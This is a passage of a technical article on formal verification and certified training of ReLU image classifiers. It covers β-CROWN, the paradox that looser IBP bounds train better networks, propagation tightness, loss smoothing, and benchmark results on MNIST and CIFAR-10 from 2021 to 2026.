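The 2025 competition was smaller, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN used clipping for the first time that year. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that the α,β-CROWN team had won four times in a row by 2024. Counting the 2025 win, the 2026 victory was its sixth.

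### What is left of the gap

In 2019, Salman and colleagues found a wide gap between what could be certified with the triangle relaxation and what attacks could disprove. These tests don't include their networks at the original settings, but the networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used allow a similar comparison. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000. The β-CROWN results and the ceilings come from *Beta-CROWN*, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the triangle LP and the ceiling was closed by β-CROWN.

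| Network, radius | Triangle LP | β-CROWN | Ceiling | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100, 0.026 | 201 | 699 | 842 | 78% |
| MNIST 9x100, 0.026 | 223 | 620 | 820 | 66% |
| MNIST 9x200, 0.015 | 307 | 735 | 911 | 71% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.12 | 242 | 727 | 732 | 99% |
| MNIST ConvBig, 0.3 | 743 | 793 | 804 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 2/255 | 373 | 463 | 481 | 83% |

β-CROWN closed between 66% and 99% of the gap on these networks. On the three fully connected networks, splitting does not deserve all the credit. There, the verifier first spent up to 80% of its time tightening l and u with mixed-integer programs.

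Progress has been slower on harder networks. On CNN-B-Adv, CROWN certified 21.5% of images and β-CROWN 46.5% in 2021. Four years later, clipping and BICCOS together reached 51.5%. The true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between that and the upper bound of 65.0%.

Larger radii make more ReLUs unstable and loosen the relaxation of each one. Chiu and colleagues observe that splitting, cuts and clipping all tend to lose their effect for this reason. But when the networks differ, a larger radius can leave fewer cases undecided. Ladner and colleagues report tests on certifiably trained CIFAR-10 networks in which α,β-CROWN timed out on 7% to 14% of images at radius 2/255, but on about 1% at 8/255. Each network was trained for the radius at which it was tested, and the networks for 8/255 were much less accurate. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems remained undecided after 1,000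 seconds each.

Splitting also can't make up for a relaxation that is far too loose. In tests with Euclidean perturbations, β-CROWN certified no images on the large MNIST network even with splitting, while SDP-CROWN certified most images without it. When the relaxation is already fairly tight, splitting can help a lot, as it did for affine-image SDP-CROWN.

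## Does training with tighter relaxations give more certifiable networks?

Certified training changes the network itself, whereas splitting, cuts and tighter relaxations leave it fixed. It computes a relaxation's bounds during training and adjusts the weights to improve them, so that the finished network is easy to certify.

### Training on a bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For one input, this is

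loss = log(1 + exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + … ),

where m_j is the margin over rival class j. The loss is close to zero when all the margins are large. For robustness, training should lower the highest loss in the ball, but finding this value is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the margins at a point found by PGD, which can make the loss too low. Certified training uses a relaxation's lower bounds on the margins, which can make the loss too high.

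Suppose there is one rival class, the true minimum margin is 2, and IBP gives a lower bound of −1. The true worst loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13, while the IBP loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. Training can lower the IBP loss by raising the true margin or by shrinking the gap between the bound and the margin. The adversarial training loss does not depend on this gap.

In practice, the training method makes a large difference to certifiability. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained CNN7, the field's standard seven-layer convolutional test network, on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. With PGD training, it classified 88.67% of images correctly and withstood attacks on 72.41%, but the verifier MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. With IBP training, standard accuracy fell to 67.49%, but certified accuracy was 55.99%.

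### The paradox

A tighter relaxation gives a loss closer to the true worst case, so it should train better networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that a tighter relaxation would do at least as well as a looser one if training always found the best weights. If relaxation A is strictly tighter than relaxation B, then A certifies every image that B certifies on the network with the highest certified accuracy under B. The best network for A therefore has at least as high a certified accuracy.

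Their experiments gave the opposite result. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a normally trained MNIST network by plotting the share of images it certified at each radius and computing the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same relaxation, using a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
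|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory | no | no |

hBox treats affine layers exactly but lets the output of each unstable ReLU take any value from 0 to u. CROWN-IBP (R) gets l and u from IBP and uses CROWN only for the final bound.

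IBP is the loosest relaxation, yet it gave the highest certified accuracy in every column. The comparison with hBox is the most informative because hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so the theorem applies. On the fully connected network, hBox's certified accuracy was still 17 points lower, so training must have missed better weights. But on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the tighter CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for IBP. All these tests used large radii, and the size of the radius affects the comparison.

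### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox by two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. DeepPoly's lower line, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 as u rises past |l|, shows how a loss can be discontinuous. Consider

ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1,

where w is a weight that training can change. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1. The ReLU's input has l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, so the slope switches at w = 0. With slope 0, DeepPoly's lower bound is 1. With slope 1, the lower line is x + w and the bound is only w.

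Moving w from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore drops the bound from 1 to 0.01, although the true minimum stays the same. Gradient descent can't easily recover from this, because it uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, and at w = 0.01 the bound rises with w. To raise the bound, training would increase w all the way to 1, even though moving it back to −0.01 would be enough.

IBP gives the exact bound of 1 for all these values of w. DeepZ gives 1 − (1 − w²)/2, which is looser but has no jump. The slope of DeepZ's lines, u/(u − l), approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so the lines converge to those of a stable ReLU. The hBox bound does jump, because hBox switches from an interval to the exact equation y = z when a ReLU becomes always on.

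Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training shifts the first layer's weights by an amount δ, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's bound in the example is quadratic in w. In deeper networks, DeepZ and CROWN multiply and add fractions that contain δ, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. The formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A function of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, but the upper limit doesn't establish how rough the loss is for a real network.

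IBP is the only relaxation in the table with both a continuous loss and low sensitivity. This fits the explanation, but the five relaxations differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which differences cause the results.

A more controlled experiment loosened IBP on MNIST by widening every interval before each ReLU. In one set of versions, the amount of widening jumped as the weights changed. With the maximum widening set to 1, certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. These versions were about equally tight, so the jumps must have harmed training.

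Looseness was also harmful. In a version without added jumps, raising the widening from 0.01 to 1 and then to 5 lowered certified accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0% and then to 13.4%. Tightness therefore helps training if the loss stays well behaved.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of their modifications beat IBP. Always using slope 1 in CROWN, for instance, removes the jump at u = |l| but creates one at u = 0, where the lower bound on the ReLU's output changes from l to 0.

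### What IBP training does to a network

IBP is very loose on a normally trained network, but not necessarily on one trained with IBP. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) measures this difference with propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means the intervals are exact.

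Suppose two hidden neurons both copy an input x between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus half the second. The output is then x/2, so its true range has width 1. IBP adds the widths of the two terms, 2 and 1, and gets 3, so the tightness is 1/3. If the output is instead the first plus half the second, the true width and the IBP width are both 3, so the tightness is 1.

For a network with two linear layers, IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. If no weight is zero, a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs has 100 combined weights, but only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely.

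Random weights rarely satisfy this condition. In a linear network, tightness at the start of training falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. With a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, it is only 0.056. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, the part of the IBP loss that comes from the perturbation increases tightness during training.

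They found the same effect in ReLU networks, measuring tightness for very small balls. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT uses no IBP bounds, IBP-R adds a weak IBP term to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
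|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
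| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP's intervals are about a thousand times too wide after PGD training at 2/255, but almost exact after IBP training at 8/255. A relaxation that is loose on ordinary networks can therefore be tight on networks trained with it, which makes the paradox less strange.

Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, it is 18 points lower with IBP training than with PGD training. Greater tightness doesn't always bring higher certified accuracy. The two networks with the highest certified accuracy at that radius have a tightness below 0.04, while at 8/255 the methods that produced tight intervals certified more images.

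Making the network wider reduces the conflict. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of CNN7, certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. Making it deeper did not help, as the share of training images that IBP could certify after IBP training peaked at seven layers.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and roughness cause the paradox, smoothing the loss should let tighter relaxations do better. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, test this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights:

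smoothed loss(w) = average of loss(w + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

In the DeepPoly example with w = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, some of the random changes put w below 0, where the bound is 1. The averaged bound is about 0.17 and rises as w falls, so the gradient points back across the jump. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives everywhere, and that its local optima are less sharp. The amount of noise has to be right. On a small network, σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

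Training can only estimate the average. One method, PGPE, draws 128 random changes to the weights, compares the loss after adding and after subtracting each, and combines the differences into a direction for the next step. It needs no gradients but is slow. The other, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two random perturbations of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster, but it isn't guaranteed to recover the smoothed gradient when the loss has jumps.

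The first experiment used CNN3, a small convolutional network. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with MN-BaB, regardless of which relaxation it was trained with. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary gradient | 91.23% | 88.76% | 90.04% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGPE | 87.02% | 90.23% | 91.53% |
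| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary gradient | 77.23% | 70.55% | 66.69% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGPE | 74.00% | 71.95% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary gradient | 37.69% | 35.75% | 36.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGPE | 34.09% | 37.51% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary gradient | 25.72% | 22.66% | 22.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGPE | 21.75% | 21.40% | 22.19% |

IBP performs best in all four settings with ordinary gradients, and DeepPoly performs best in all four with PGPE. The best overall result comes from DeepPoly with PGPE at the smaller radii and from IBP with ordinary gradients at the larger ones. Only the PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network, so comparisons within a row are fairer than those between rows.

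RGS made it possible to train larger networks. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP, a strong recent method, minimises a weighted sum of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

| Network | Parameters | IBP | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | not tested | 56.36% | not tested | 59.34% |
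| CNN7 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | 64.41% | too slow | too slow |

The MTL-IBP figure for CNN7 comes from *CTBENCH*. Balauca and colleagues list 63.24%, which *CTBENCH* gives as the result from the original MTL-IBP paper.

On CNN5, DeepPoly beats IBP by almost 8 points even without smoothing, and smoothing adds less than 2 points more, so the paradox is not universal. This test uses a smaller radius and a much stronger final verifier than the CIFAR-10 test of Jovanović and colleagues, and either change could explain the different result.

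DeepPoly with RGS is also the best method on both networks where it could run. But DeepPoly takes too much computation to train CNN7, which is 14 times as large as CNN5-L. So far, MTL-IBP on CNN7 gives the better result despite its looser bounds, certifying 5 points more than DeepPoly with RGS on CNN5-L.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The leading methods for ReLU networks still use IBP, but less of it. SABR applies it to a smaller input box, and MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a low weight. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest, and STAPS does the same on SABR's smaller box. The resulting losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low loss doesn't prove robustness. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

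Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is accurate but hard to certify. CC-Dist, from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), trains a student to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. At 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% of 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains the student to match its class probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's on the originals.

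Some of the reported progress may come from better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for settings automatically, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. They report a range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, and the table includes one for each radius. All results are for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, and each pair lists standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

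| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 | Verifier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | MN-BaB | Mao and colleagues |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | MN-BaB | Mao and colleagues |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | MN-BaB | Mao and colleagues |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | MN-BaB | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | MN-BaB | Mao and colleagues |
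| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | OVAL | De Palma |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | α,β-CROWN | Melis and colleagues |

Ordinary training gives CNN7 a standard accuracy of 91.27%. At 2/255, the networks in the table trained with methods newer than IBP score about 10 to 17 points lower. At 8/255, they score more than 35 points lower and are still certified on only about a third of images.

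At the larger radius, the newer methods have barely improved on IBP. All nine certified accuracies are within one point of each other, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The limit may come from ReLU networks themselves, as De Palma suggests. SortNet, a different kind of network whose design limits how much its output can change with its input, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy at this radius.

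The published figures are also somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method.

Their search also produced new evidence on tightness. The full CROWN-IBP method mixes CROWN-IBP bounds with plain IBP bounds, in proportions that can change during training. At 2/255, retuned CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for retuned IBP. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was lower than IBP's, at 34.41% against 35.35%. The best mixtures at 2/255 kept more weight on the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds at the end of training, while at 8/255 that weight had to be close to zero.

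### Tightness in the final check

Tighter relaxations are much more clearly useful after training, when the weights are fixed and jumps and roughness in the loss no longer matter. De Palma notes that certified training mostly uses IBP, while the branch-and-bound verifiers that check the finished networks use tighter bounds.

A network trained with loose bounds may still need a strong verifier. The original MTL-IBP network for 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255, branch and bound raised certified accuracy by less than a percentage point, from 34.64% to 35.44%.

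How many more images a stronger verifier could certify depends on how the network was trained. At 2/255, MN-BaB certified 55.99% of images for the IBP-trained CNN7 in *CTBENCH*, and attacks showed that at most 56.10% were robust, so a perfect verifier could gain only about a tenth of a point. For the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 64.41% and 67.69%, which leaves room for about three points. The PGD-trained network had by far the largest gap, since it withstood attacks on 72.41% of images but was almost impossible to certify.
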